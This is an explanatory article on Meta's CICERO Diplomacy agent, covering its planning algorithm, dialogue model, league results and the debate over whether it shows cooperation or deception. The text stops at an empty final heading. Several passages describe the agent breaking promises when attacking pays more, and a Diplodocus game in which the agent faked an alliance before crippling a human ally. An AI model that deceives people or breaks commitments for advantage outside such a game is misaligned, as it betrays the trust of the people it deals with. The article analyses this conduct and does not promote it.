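# Meta's CICERO: cooperative AI research or an advance in persuasion and strategic planning?

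## CICERO, the game of Diplomacy and the two readings of the result

CICERO is an artificial intelligence (AI) agent that plays the board game Diplomacy and negotiates with the other players in ordinary written English. Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced it on 22 November 2022. The same day, the journal *Science* put a paper by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues online. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* reported that the agent had entered an online league of human players and finished near the top. Earlier programs had beaten people at chess, Go and poker, games in which talking does not help a player, but Diplomacy players spend much of their time talking.

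Meta presented the result as progress in cooperation between people and machines. Some people who worry about advanced AI saw a program that plans conquest and persuades humans to help. The work still matters to the field. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), which offers software that lets general-purpose language models play the game without special training, calls CICERO its most notable predecessor.

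### The game

In Diplomacy, a game without dice that Allan Calhamer designed in the 1950s, seven players each control one of the European powers of 1901: Austria-Hungary, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a map of 75 provinces, 34 of which contain a supply centre, a scoring territory that also sustains one army or fleet. Each player starts with three or four centres and as many units, builds units after gaining centres and disbands units after losing them. A player who holds 18 centres wins outright.

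Each turn opens with private conversations between pairs of players, who may say whatever they like and don't have to keep their promises. Meta AI warns in its guide to the game that players can "misrepresent their plans and double-deal". Each player then secretly writes one order for each of their units, and all the orders take effect at the same time.

Promises matter because of the rule on support. Every unit has the same strength, so an army that attacks an occupied province alone fails. It needs a neighbouring unit to stay in place and support the attack, which makes it two against one. A player with three or four units seldom has a spare one in the right place, but a unit may support any player's unit, so the obvious solution is to ask another player.

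Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate this with a bargain between Austria and Italy. Austria wants support into Bohemia, and Italy asks for support into Bulgaria in return. Austria replies that its army in Serbia will support Italy's move from Greece. If a lone enemy army holds Bulgaria and Austria keeps its word, the attack succeeds. If Austria has ordered something else, Italy learns of it only when the orders are revealed, too late to change its own.

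CICERO plays full-press Diplomacy, in which players negotiate privately. In the no-press variant, players only submit orders, though they can still use these to signal to one another, as *No Press Diplomacy* (2019) points out. Researchers worked on no-press play for years before CICERO because it let them avoid the problem of language.

### How a game is scored

Many games end without an outright winner, because the surviving players agree to a draw or the game reaches a turn limit. Gray and colleagues then use the sum-of-squares score, in which each player's share is proportional to the square of its supply centres:

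$$\text{score}_i = \frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}$$

Here $C_i$ is the number of centres that player $i$ holds, and the sum runs over the players. Suppose three players survive with 16, 10 and 8 centres. The squares are 256, 100 and 64, which add up to 420, so the scores are about 61%, 24% and 15%. The leader has 47% of the centres but 61% of the score, so the rule rewards getting well ahead.

Diplomacy is a constant-sum game because the players' scores always add up to 100%, an average of 14.3% for each of the seven. A gain for one player means a loss for others, but two players can both gain if a third loses, as Austria and Italy can when Turkey does. Their interests partly agree and partly conflict, which researchers call a mixed-motive situation. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) notes that the game's design forces players into alliances even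 though only one of them can win.

### The agent

A language model is a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict which words come next, which lets it write text. Imitation learning trains a program on records of human behaviour to predict what a human would do. In self-play, an agent learns by playing games against copies of itself. A value function is a learned estimate of each player's expected final score from a given board position.

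Self-play produced the strongest Go programs, but copies of a single program can settle on habits that no human shares. Bakhtin and colleagues had already run into this problem when one of their self-play algorithms, which was superhuman in two-player Diplomacy, did poorly in games with several people. Imitation alone has a different weakness, which Meta AI (2022) illustrates in its announcement with a player who tells the agent he is glad it agreed to leave Paris. In the records of human games, such a message appears only after a real agreement, so an agent that only imitates might leave Paris even if there was no agreement.

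CICERO combines these methods in three parts. The dialogue model, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training), learned first from internet text and then from 40,408 human games with about 12.9 million messages. The strategic module predicts the other players' moves from the board and the conversations, then chooses CICERO's own moves with a planning algorithm that balances expected score against similarity to human play. The planned moves for CICERO and its conversation partner make up the intent, and the dialogue model writes a message to fit it. Filters then remove messages that are nonsensical, contradict the intent or would lower CICERO's expected score. CICERO recomputes the intent whenever it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it plays its own moves from the latest intent.

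### The league test

From 19 August to 13 October 2022, the team entered CICERO in 40 games of a "blitz" league on the website webDiplomacy.net. Negotiation turns lasted five minutes so a game could finish within two hours. Players could not see one another's usernames, and Meta did not reveal that CICERO was a bot until the research was over. In 72 hours of play, CICERO faced 82 different people and sent 5,277 messages, about 130 a game.

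CICERO's mean score was 25.8%, against 12.4% for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game and second of the 19 who played five or more. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

Meta's publicity says CICERO achieved "more than double the average score", which is accurate but a little flattering. The seven players' scores add up to 100%, so CICERO's 25.8% leaves the other six with an average of 12.4%, and its own success lowers the figure it is compared with. CICERO scored about 1.8 times the 14.3% that an average player earns, which is still a strong result. The tournament is weaker evidence because the organisers ranked players by their best three games out of a maximum of six. This favours people who enter often, and only six of the 21 players played at least five games.

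Forty games is also a small sample. SearchBot, the no-press agent that Gray and colleagues built, scored 26.6% over 116 anonymous games on the same website, with a standard error of 3.2 points. The same spread over 40 games would give a standard error of a little over five points, less than half the gap between CICERO and an average player. SearchBot ranked 17th of 901 no-press players without sending any messages, which shows that an agent can score this well at Diplomacy on moves alone. It does not show that CICERO's messages were useless, because the two agents played different variants against different opponents.

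The format probably helped CICERO. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who has played the game online, argued in *On the Diplomacy AI* that a program can send detailed replies to six people at once, which a human with five minutes cannot do. Anonymity also kept opponents from adapting to a bot's habits. He would not have expected CICERO, as it stood, to do well at a world championship with full-length turns. Bakhtin and colleagues partly agree. They suspect that time pressure helped CICERO's mistakes pass unnoticed, and they call longer negotiations a further challenge. "Human-level" fairly describes CICERO's anonymous blitz play, but the league did not test slower games.

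### Two readings

Meta AI's guide to the game, which also reports the league results, has the heading "A breakthrough in cooperative AI". Yann LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist, used nearly the same words on Meta AI's *AI at Meta presents Cicero*. Cooperative AI is research on AI systems that help people and machines find and keep mutually beneficial arrangements. The case for including CICERO is straightforward, since nobody gets far in Diplomacy alone. An agent has to work out what a partner wants, propose something that suits both of them and be believed. Meta's announcement claims that people "often favored working with CICERO over other human participants", but gives no figure for this. The company hoped the same technology would lead to assistants that teach people new skills over a long conversation.

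Meta was open about the persuasion. It lists negotiating, persuading and cooperating in the title of its blog post, and in the opening paragraph it calls for agents that can do all of this "to achieve strategic goals". In the newsroom version, *CICERO*, Meta lists using language "to convince people to form alliances" among the game's requirements and says that CICERO can play only Diplomacy.

The critics thought the friendly vocabulary hid what the game rewards. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, an essay from the weeks after the release, collects several of their reactions. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson described a system learning to plan world conquest, negotiate with humans and then betray them. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, saw few realistic benefits in the work and remarked that Meta's talk of trust and cooperation "left out some relevant verbs". The essay sorts the worries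 into three: better strategy, better deception and persuasion, and a laboratory culture in which people saw nothing wrong with the project. It rejects the first two, though with low confidence, arguing that CICERO applied known techniques to a new game.

Even praise from Meta's side could support either reading. Andrew Goff, a three-time world champion and co-author of the *Science* paper, admired CICERO's empathy and also called it "ruthless", in remarks quoted in *Human-level Full-Press Diplomacy (some bare facts)*. The question remains unsettled. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites CICERO as a case of "premeditated deception". *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) acknowledges that the team engineered CICERO toward honesty but still classes it as deceptive because of what its messages led other players to believe.

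### What would count as evidence

The final score is not enough to choose between these readings. Diplomacy is a constant-sum game, so a high score always comes at other players' expense, no matter how well the player treated its allies.

Supporting Meta's reading requires evidence about whether people who worked with CICERO ended up better off than they would have without it, whether they chose it when they had other offers, and whether its moves matched its messages. It would also help to know whether the method works when people and machines have mostly the same goals, since that is where Meta hoped to use it.

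The critics' charge about planning holds only if CICERO's strategic methods were a real advance and carry over to tasks outside the game. Their charge of manipulation holds only if its messages changed what players did in ways that hurt them, or if it led players to believe something, then made that belief false and gained from their having believed it.

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) measured some of this in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. They asked players to write down their planned moves before any talk. They count a message as persuasive if the recipient then makes a move that the sender suggested and that was not in the original plan, and a commitment as broken if a player does not make a move it said it would make. Both definitions are usefully strict about behaviour but reveal little about motive. A tip that helps both players counts as persuasion, and a broken commitment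 may be an honest change of plan that the player failed to mention.

The same finding can also support both readings. An agent that predicts well what its neighbour will do can use the prediction to offer a good deal or to time an attack. A skill or tool that can serve both helpful and harmful ends is called dual-use, and evidence that an agent has such a skill does not show which end the skill serves.

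Both readings rest on the assumption that CICERO's messages affected its results. Wongkamjan and colleagues object that the original evaluation looked only at whether the agent won, which doesn't show whether its success came from its language or its moves. If it came mostly from the moves, the league result provides little evidence about either cooperation or persuasion, and only the critics' worry about planning still applies.

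## Strategic planning: how CICERO chooses its moves and messages

CICERO's strategic module plans by predicting what would follow from each available action and using those predictions to choose one. Bakhtin and colleagues give an example of how a conversation affects this planning. CICERO, playing France, is fighting England and has just offered to end the fight. The team tried three different replies from England in the same position.

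In one scenario, England agrees to leave the English Channel if CICERO, playing France, pulls its fleet back to the North Atlantic. CICERO puts the chance that England will withdraw at 85%, pulls back its own fleet and starts moving its armies away from the coast. In another, England refuses because it expects a betrayal. CICERO puts the chance of an English attack at about 90%, sends its fleet against Edinburgh and leaves its armies on the coast. In the third, England agrees on condition that France also moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland. CICERO pulls back the fleet but keeps the armies in place, because leaving both provinces would make it too exposed.

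Messages therefore change CICERO's plans, but a message alone does not make it choose a move that looks bad. Achieving both takes several steps, which CICERO repeats during the turn as it sends and receives messages.

### Narrowing down the moves

Each calculation starts with the imitation policy, a language model trained on human games to predict every player's orders. It takes as input the board, the recent moves and CICERO's own conversations. It gives a probability for each action, meaning a complete set of orders for one player's units.

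Mentioning an agreement that never existed can mislead this model, as in Meta's Paris example. Bakhtin and colleagues describe a position in which the model gives a 94% chance that England will ship an army to Norway. Russia, which would much rather see the army go elsewhere, then thanks England for agreeing to ship it to Belgium. England never agreed to this, but the model now gives Belgium an 85% chance. The team says planning removes this weakness, because the planner also checks whether the move would be good for England.

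The planner cannot check every possible action, so it considers about 35 per player. It samples 30 from the imitation policy, but this is slow and misses unusual but strong moves. CICERO therefore also draws up to 1,024 actions from a faster policy, which was trained through self-play and ignores messages, and takes the 30 that this policy rates most likely. From the combined 60, it keeps the 35 that the imitation policy rates most likely.

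Even after this cut, seven players with 35 actions each have about 64 billion possible combinations, and CICERO can only sample them. The cut also limits how unusual its play can be, because the planner may never consider a very strong move that almost no human would make.

### Predicting the other players

A forecast that assumes people play as they usually do will miss the occasions when a player spots something better. A forecast that assumes they maximise their score will miss human habits. CICERO's planning algorithm, piKL, mixes the two. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced it by giving each player the following objective:

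$$U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the policy of player $i$, meaning a probability for each of that player's candidate actions, and $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of everyone else. The term $u_i$ is the score that player $i$ can expect if all of them follow these policies. The imitation policy for player $i$ is $\tau_i$, which the literature also calls the anchor policy. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

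$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i) = \sum_a \pi_i(a) \log \frac{\pi_i(a)}{\tau_i(a)}$$

It is zero when the player does exactly what the imitation policy predicts, and it grows as the player puts more weight on actions that humans seldom choose. The anchor strength, $\lambda$, determines how heavily the player is penalized for departing from human habits.

If the other players' policies stay fixed, calculus gives the policy that maximises this objective. Setting the derivative to zero makes $\log \pi_i(a)$ equal to $\log \tau_i(a) + Q_i(a)/\lambda$ plus a constant, or in other words:

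$$\pi_i(a) \propto \tau_i(a) \, \exp\!\left(\frac{Q_i(a)}{\lambda}\right)$$

$Q_i(a)$ is the average value to player $i$ of taking action $a$, given what the other players have done in the calculation so far. The sign $\propto$ means the planner rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose that England has promised to leave France alone. The imitation policy gives a probability of 0.8 that England keeps the promise and 0.2 that it attacks. Keeping the promise has a value of 0.15, a 15% share of the final score, and attacking has a value of 0.20. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the weight on keeping the promise is $0.8 \times e^{0.15/0.3} \approx 1.32$ and the weight on attacking is $0.2 \times e^{0.20/0.3} \approx 0.39$, so the predicted chance of an attack is about 23%, barely above the 20% that imitation gives. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the same five-point advantage multiplies the odds of an attack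 by $e^5$, or about 148, and the predicted chance rises to about 97%.

$\lambda$ is also the gain in expected score that multiplies a player's odds of choosing the better action by $e$ (about 2.7). When $\lambda$ is 0.3, this takes a gain of 30 points, which almost no single move offers, but when $\lambda$ is 0.01, one point is enough.

Jacob and colleagues tested the rule in no-press Diplomacy. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, their agent predicted human orders about as accurately as pure imitation did, and it scored 1.4 times as high as pure imitation did against six imitation agents. With $\lambda$ at 0.001, it scored slightly higher than agents that searched without a tie to human play, and it predicted human orders better than those agents did. Staying somewhat close to human play did not weaken the agent and may have strengthened it slightly.

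No single value of $\lambda$ suits every opponent, since some players follow habit and others calculate. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues therefore replaced the fixed number with a range of values, each representing a type of player, in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022). They call this version DiL-piKL, for "distributional lambda". CICERO uses six equally weighted values, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.001 to 0.3. In the example above, averaging the predictions for all six types gives roughly a 68% chance that England attacks.

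CICERO raises these values when the outcome of a position is hard to estimate, because the team had the impression that people respond less to small differences in value when a lot is uncertain. It also multiplies them by ten on the opening turn, so that its forecasts and its own openings stay as varied as human ones.

### Merging the forecasts and choosing a move

CICERO runs DiL-piKL separately with each of the six other players because its conversations with them are private. If CICERO, playing Italy, discusses a move to Venice with Austria, France has not heard that conversation and cannot react to it. A single calculation for all seven players would treat the conversation as public knowledge.

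Each of these pairwise calculations takes 256 rounds. In each round, CICERO and the other player each draw a value of $\lambda$ and then an action from the rule above. The message-blind self-play policy chooses actions for the remaining five players. A simulator applies the rules to all seven sets of orders, and the value function estimates the final scores from the resulting position. These estimates update $Q$ for the next round, so each side gradually adapts to the other. The average over all rounds is CICERO's forecast for the other player.

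In theory, piKL converges to an equilibrium, a state in which no player can improve their own objective by changing only their own policy. But an equilibrium does not guarantee a good result in a game with more than two players. The calculation is useful to CICERO mainly as a forecast.

The six separate forecasts still do not account for how the other players coordinate among themselves. Bakhtin and colleagues give the example of Germany promising France support into either Ruhr or Munich, in a conversation CICERO cannot see. France will move to whichever of the two Germany supports. If CICERO forecasts each country's choice independently and gives both options even odds, it will pair a French move to Ruhr with German support for Munich a quarter of the time, a combination that makes no sense.

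CICERO corrects for this by sampling 1,000 combinations of the other players' actions and giving each a weight:

$$w(a_{-i}) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(a_{-i})}{\prod_{j \neq i} \pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(a_j)}$$

The numerator is the probability that the self-play policy $\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}$ gives to the whole combination. The denominator is the probability the combination would have if every player acted independently. Suppose the self-play policy gives 45% to each of the two matching pairs of orders for France and Germany, and 5% to each of the mismatched pairs. Independent choices would give every pair 25%, so the matching pairs get a weight of 1.8 and the mismatched ones 0.2. After the correction, France and Germany agree in 90% of sampled futures.

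CICERO then picks its own action by maximising

$$u_i(a_i, \pi_{-i}) + \lambda \log \tau_i(a_i), \qquad \lambda = 0.003$$

This is equivalent to choosing the most probable action under the piKL rule with a very small anchor strength. CICERO models other players as following habit to varying degrees, but its own choices follow habit much less.

CICERO's promises only weakly constrain its moves. In the earlier example, if CICERO had promised to keep the peace, and the imitation policy gave peace a probability of 0.8 and attack 0.2, the imitation term would favour peace by $0.003 \times \log 4$, or about 0.4 of a percentage point of expected score. The attack is worth five points more, so CICERO would attack. Even if the imitation policy gave peace a probability of 99%, the advantage would be only 1.4 points. CICERO's own messages do affect its moves, since they are part of the imitation policy's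 input, but they mostly matter when the moves have nearly equal value.

### Where the values come from

All of this depends on CICERO's value function, which takes the current and previous board states and the recent orders as input, but no messages.

Human games alone would have given the program only about 100,000 final results to learn from, and the result of a long game is weak evidence of the value of any one position along the way. Self-play supplies as many games as the computers can run. On each turn, the program plans with its current networks and then adjusts them. It moves its value estimate for a position towards the average estimate for the positions that could follow, and its self-play policy towards the actions favoured in planning. Over many games, the networks learn much of what the planning found. Ordinary self-play can drift into non-human conventions that work badly with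 people. To prevent this, the planning in these games stays anchored to a fixed imitation policy.

Generating conversations for every turn of every self-play game would take far too much computation. But the human players in the archive had already talked before they made their moves. When two allies arrange a joint attack in private, their orders fit together, and a model that predicts all seven players' orders jointly will learn this pattern. The team therefore anchored self-play to the joint pattern of human moves instead of to each player's moves separately, a variant called CoShar piKL, for "correlated and shared". In practice, the team used an approximation because the full calculation would have to consider too many combinations.

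A test by Bakhtin and colleagues suggests that the values reflect coordination. Against six imitation agents that coordinated their moves, an agent with the new value function scored 55%, compared with 47% for one whose value function came from the self-play method behind Diplodocus, Meta's earlier no-press agent. Among agents that did not coordinate, the agent with the new function scored 22% and the one with the older function scored 26%. The team expected this, since a value function based on secret coordination will be inaccurate for positions where there isn't any.

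The value function can therefore account for the formation of alliances, but not for what anyone has said. It assigns the same value to a position whether CICERO has just broken a promise or had promised nothing, as long as the board and the orders that led to it are the same.

### From moves to messages

After choosing its own move, CICERO picks a move for the person it is writing to, favouring the one that helps CICERO most among those it rates as likely for that person. These two moves form an intent, which CICERO passes to the dialogue model along with the conversation and the state of the board.

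In an example by Bakhtin and colleagues, CICERO plays England, and its message to France changes with its plan. If it plans to land an army in Belgium, it asks France for support there. If it plans to send the army to Norway instead, it offers to support a French move into Belgium. The dialogue model learned this connection between plans and messages from human messages labelled with intents, rather than from handwritten rules.

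The archive records players' messages and orders but not their intentions, so Bakhtin and colleagues had to infer those labels. Final orders are a poor guide, since people lie and change their plans. The researchers instead defined a message's intent as the moves that the sender and recipient would most likely make if they stopped talking right after it. They trained a model to predict those moves, leaving the turns that looked most deceptive out of the training data. To make it predict as if the conversation had ended, they added an invented message from each player saying that they had entered their orders. On 194 hand-labelled messages, the predictions included the right orders 97% of the time, compared with 77% for the basic version.

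To find out whether intents improved the messages, two expert players rated the output of three models in 126 game situations. A plain language model produced messages consistent with the plan 76% of the time. Adding the state of the board raised this to 83%, and adding intents raised it to 93%, a gain of 12 messages out of 126 over the board-state model. The share of messages the experts rated notably high quality rose from 21% to 29% and then 37%. Both raters were co-authors, and they had picked the situations for being interesting. But they did not know which model had written each message, so the improvement is probably real, even if its exact size is uncertain.

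Intents also let the dialogue model describe moves that the planner has already checked, instead of working out which moves are legal and sensible as it writes, a task it does badly.

The dialogue model still makes mistakes, so CICERO filters every message before sending it. The main filter is a set of 16 classifiers that the team trained to distinguish real human messages from damaged ones. They made the damaged messages by swapping place names, by blanking out half of a message and using a weak model to fill in the gaps, and by generating text with a model that was given little information about the game. Some classifiers specialise in mistakes with numbers, negations or reasons, which the dialogue model had trouble with. If any classifier rates a message as likely enough to be nonsense, CICERO discards it and tries again.

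The classifiers caught 83% of the nonsense in an evaluation set of 362 expert-labelled messages, but they rejected 53% of all the messages generated in the league games. Filtering reduced the median message length in the team's test set by about 7%, but by less than 2% among messages of at least 30 characters, so the classifiers showed little bias against longer messages.

Another filter checks whether a message fits the intent. It compares the probability of CICERO's planned move before and after adding the message to the conversation, and rejects the message if the probability drops too far. In a test on 1,013 messages, it caught 65% of the contradictions but also rejected 24% of the acceptable messages. The test set contained only 20 contradictions, so the 65% is a rough figure. A separate filter scores messages by their likely effect on the recipient and removes strategic blunders. Simpler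 checks block repetition, insults and remarks about things like time zones, which the dialogue model imitates from human chat without having any information about them.

Some errors got through anyway. In one test game CICERO, playing Austria, asked Italy to move an army into Venice and a little later told Italy that it did not like the move. Italy replied that CICERO had suggested it.

### How much the planning adds

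The team measured the value of individual parts by removing them and playing simulated games, 280 for each pairing. In each game, one agent played against six copies of a different agent, so it would average a score of 14.3% if the two were equally strong. The imitation agent in these games picks its moves and intents by predicting what a strong human would do, without planning.

| The single agent | Score against six imitation agents | Score against six CICEROs |
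|---|---|---|
| CICERO | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| CICERO with a value function learned only from human games | 25.8% | 8.2% |
| CICERO without intents or filters | 35.5% | 14.5% |
| CICERO without nonsense filters | 35.8% | not tested |
| CICERO sending no messages | 13.7% | not tested |
| CICERO sending no messages and ignoring those it receives | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| Imitation agent | 14.3% | 4.5% |

The figures have margins of error of about half a percentage point to two points. The clearest result concerns planning as a whole. One imitation agent among six CICEROs gets 4.5%, less than a third of an equal share. Sending too few messages does not explain this, because a version that sent far more got only 4.8%.

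Self-play also improves CICERO's play. With a value function learned only from human games, its score against imitation agents drops from 32.0% to 25.8%, though it still plays much better than they do. Against six full CICEROs, the same change cuts its score from 14.3% to 8.2%. A better value function seems to matter more when the opponents also plan well.

Oddly, removing intents and filters seems to help, which Bakhtin and colleagues attribute to a flaw in the imitation agents used as opponents. In human games, people who exchange many friendly messages tend to treat each other well, so an imitation agent becomes friendlier towards anyone who writes to it a lot. An agent without filters sends more messages, so it benefits whatever they contain. When the team let CICERO send about four times as many messages, its score against imitation agents rose from 32.0% to 50.4%. Against six CICEROs,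 the same change made almost no difference.

The silent CICERO's low score against imitation agents is limited as evidence in the same way. Good moves cannot make up for silence when opponents respond to the number of messages, and human players may or may not behave that way. The expert ratings are better evidence of message quality. The comparisons among CICERO agents are more useful for judging the planning, because those opponents are hard to win over with chatter alone.

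No-press games are a cleaner test of planning because players exchange no messages. Diplodocus uses DiL-piKL without any language. In their paper on the agent, Bakhtin and colleagues report that Meta entered two versions in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, some of them experts. The two versions had the highest average scores of all participants who played more than two games. Meta therefore had a planner that could outplay strong humans before it added conversation.

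### What kind of planning this is

CICERO searches one turn ahead, simulating the orders for the current turn and using the value function to estimate what follows. Chess and Go programs explore long branching sequences of moves, but the usual method for doing so fails when all the players move at once.

A short search can still produce far-sighted play, because self-play trains the value estimates to reflect later consequences. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes recollections from Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on CICERO and played many games against Diplodocus. In one game Diplodocus, as England, gave up its entire homeland, so it could not build new units. It later retook the homeland and finished in a very strong position.

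In another game, Diplodocus, playing Italy, moved into one of Zijlstra's home centres and then made up for it by repeatedly supporting his units, although the support served no tactical purpose. Zijlstra took this as an offer of alliance. When he began to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed, Diplodocus attacked at once and crippled his position.

CICERO could have done this without planning a trap over several turns, though it looks like one to the other player. An agent that picks the best move each turn could offer support while cooperation benefits it and attack when an opening appears, without ever representing the whole sequence. We can't tell from Zijlstra's account whether CICERO planned the sequence or chose each move separately, because nobody can read a plan from the value network. The answer makes little difference to the player being attacked, but it matters a great deal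 for judging whether such agents form long-term schemes.

CICERO reasons about conversation in a more limited way than it reasons about the board. Bakhtin and colleagues state that it reasons about dialogue only through the players' actions in the current turn, and that it does not model how a message might affect a relationship over the rest of the game. The intents include moves for the next turn, but CICERO generates those by imitation instead of planning to save time. The team also notes that intents give CICERO no real control over asking questions, explaining its moves or choosing when to reveal information.

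This limit counts against both readings of CICERO. The planner cannot work out that honesty now will earn an ally later, which is what a human player means by building trust, or that winning someone's confidence this year would let it gain more from a betrayal three years later. Anything CICERO does along these lines comes from imitating people or from patterns in the moves.

Much of the system works only for Diplomacy. The planner needs an exact simulator of the rules, a list of candidate actions, a numerical score and a large archive of human play (125,261 games). The dialogue model needs messages that someone can translate into orders. *Democratizing Diplomacy* describes the human data and the specialised parts as the drawbacks of Meta's approach. A trade negotiation has no simulator to predict the result of each offer, and the parties rarely agree on how to score the outcome.

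The principle behind piKL generalizes better. Jacob and colleagues got similar results by adding search to imitation models in chess and Go. Search raised the share of moves the models predicted correctly from 53.2% to 54.3% for chess players with ratings in the 1900s, and from 57.8% to 58.5% for Go professionals. These gains are small, but the models with search also won more than 85% of their games against the original imitation models. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) applies the method to Hanabi, a card game in which all the players are on the same team. It uses different values of $\lambda$ to represent people of different skill, then trains a partner to play well with them. The kind of forecast CICERO uses to decide when to attack a neighbour can therefore also help a program cooperate with a teammate.

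The other general lesson concerns test-time computation, the work a system does when it acts rather than during training. For the league games, Bakhtin and colleagues gave each of the six conversations its own machine, with a seventh to update the orders. Machines of this kind had eight graphics processors, and a single message took 10 to 30 seconds to produce. Two of their tests of the networks give only a rough idea of how much this computation helps, because the team did not design them as a pair. An agent that played directly from the self-play policy, without search, scored 20% against six coordinated imitation agents, while an agent that searched with the self-play value function scored 55% against opponents of the same kind. *DipLLM* (2025), which fine-tunes a language model for no-press play, reports a similar 20.8% for CICERO without search against a pool of other agents.

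Later reasoning models also use extra computation before they answer, but they do it by generating text and need no simulator or list of moves. CICERO's planner needs both, so using it outside Diplomacy would require rebuilding most of it.

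## Cooperation: what CICERO showed about working with people

AI researchers use "cooperation" for cases in which agents look for ways to improve their joint welfare. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) add in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that it must also have been possible for the agents to end up worse off, since otherwise they had no problem to solve.

Coordination, which is narrower, means fitting actions together when several combinations would work. For example, drivers all benefit from keeping to the same side of the road, it hardly matters which, and nobody gains by cheating. The bargain between Austria and Italy takes coordination, because Austria has to support exactly the move that Italy orders. It also takes trust, because either might do better by ordering something else. Collusion is cooperation that defeats a useful kind of competition, as when firms agree on prices or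 students share answers in an exam.

How much parties can cooperate depends on how far their interests agree. Interests range from fully shared, where whatever helps one party helps the others, to fully opposed, where every gain for one is a loss for the rest and cooperation is impossible. Situations between these extremes are called mixed-motive. Dafoe and colleagues argue that almost any game with more than two players is mixed-motive, even a constant-sum game, because two players can usually gain by joining forces against a third.

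### What the research agenda asked for

Dafoe and colleagues thought AI research had paid too much attention to pure conflict. They sorted papers by keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" and looked at what different fields cited. Work on pure conflict received 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers, compared with 2% in economics. The keywords are a rough guide, but the most famous results of the time, in chess, Go, poker and StarCraft, also involved pure conflict.

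"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" proposed cooperative AI as a field and organised its problems under four headings: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Each later heading covers a way cooperation can fail even after the problems under the earlier ones are solved.

Two researchers who want to work together may choose different problems because one doesn't know what the other prefers, which they can solve by understanding each other's preferences. Two hunters who could catch a stag together may know each other's preferences perfectly and still hunt hares alone, because hunting a stag without help is the worst outcome. They can solve this by talking beforehand. Talking doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if neither does, but a player who defects alone gets 1.5 and leaves the other with −0.5. Each player scores higher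 by defecting, whatever the other does, so cooperation requires a commitment, such as a binding promise to cooperate if the other does. Institutions are the conventions, norms and formal rules that make such commitments possible.

Dafoe and five co-authors made the case to a wider audience in a 2021 comment in *Nature*, also titled *Cooperative AI*. Bakhtin and colleagues quote its claim that real-world relationships "almost always involve a mixture of common and conflicting interests", and note that it gives Diplomacy as an example of an environment for studying cooperation. Meta's phrase "cooperative AI" therefore refers to an existing research programme whose researchers had already suggested Diplomacy.

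The case for counting CICERO as progress in cooperative AI research rests on three claims. First, the method used to master two-player games does not prepare an agent to play with people. Second, tying the agent to human behaviour fixes this. Third, conversation then lets CICERO coordinate with people better than it could in silence.

### Why self-play is not enough

In a balanced two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, each player has a strategy that does not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. John von Neumann proved this in 1928, and self-play can find such a strategy. The game may have several equilibria, but they are interchangeable, so neither player does worse if the two choose strategies from different equilibria.

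This guarantee doesn't hold in cooperative games. In the driving example, suppose each driver scores 1 for a safe trip and 0 for a crash. Both driving on the left and both driving on the right are equilibria. An agent that has practised only with copies of itself will have settled on one side, say the left, and have a perfect record, but it will score 0 among people who drive on the right. More computing power doesn't help, because the rules of the game don't specify which side people use.

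Language is the clearest example, since agents that learn to communicate from scratch have no reason to arrive at English. Bakhtin and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which self-play agents did well at their task using messages that people could not interpret. No-press Diplomacy is a more demanding test of the argument because players exchange no messages, so they can disagree only about what moves mean and how neighbours should treat each other.

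Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, ran that test with an agent called DORA, which learned without any human games. A player often has more than $10^{20}$ legal actions in a turn, so DORA trains one network to propose plausible actions and another to estimate the value of positions. To find actions that the first network would miss, DORA takes a good action, changes the orders of a few neighboring units, and adds the best variant to its candidates if that improves its result. It then computes an approximate equilibrium among the candidates and uses that equilibrium to train both networks.

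DORA became superhuman in a two-player version of the game, France against Austria. In the seven-player game, one agent built from human data did extremely poorly against six copies of DORA, but a single DORA also did badly when it played with six agents built from human data.

An agent that was simply weak would have lost both ways. The better explanation is that each group had its own conventions, and an outsider did worse because it didn't share them. Bakhtin and colleagues call this the first strong evidence that Diplomacy has more than one equilibrium. The opponents were programs imitating people, so the experiment doesn't directly show a clash with people themselves. However, the CICERO paper reports poor results with real people, which supports the same explanation.

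Starting self-play from a network that already imitates people helped DORA against human-like opponents, but Bakhtin and colleagues found in their 2022 work on Diplodocus that an agent trained this way still drifts away from human conventions. They therefore penalized departures from human play throughout training, using the piKL method that CICERO's planner also uses.

The 200-game tournament tested this on people, with one bot and six anonymous humans in each game. The two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third in a rating model that adjusts for the strength of the opposition.

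This is good evidence that an agent can learn to play within human conventions. It is weaker evidence of cooperation, because an agent needs to know the same conventions to attack an ally at the right moment, as Diplodocus did to Zijlstra. The tournament also involved no conversation, the ability that CICERO added.

### What conversation added

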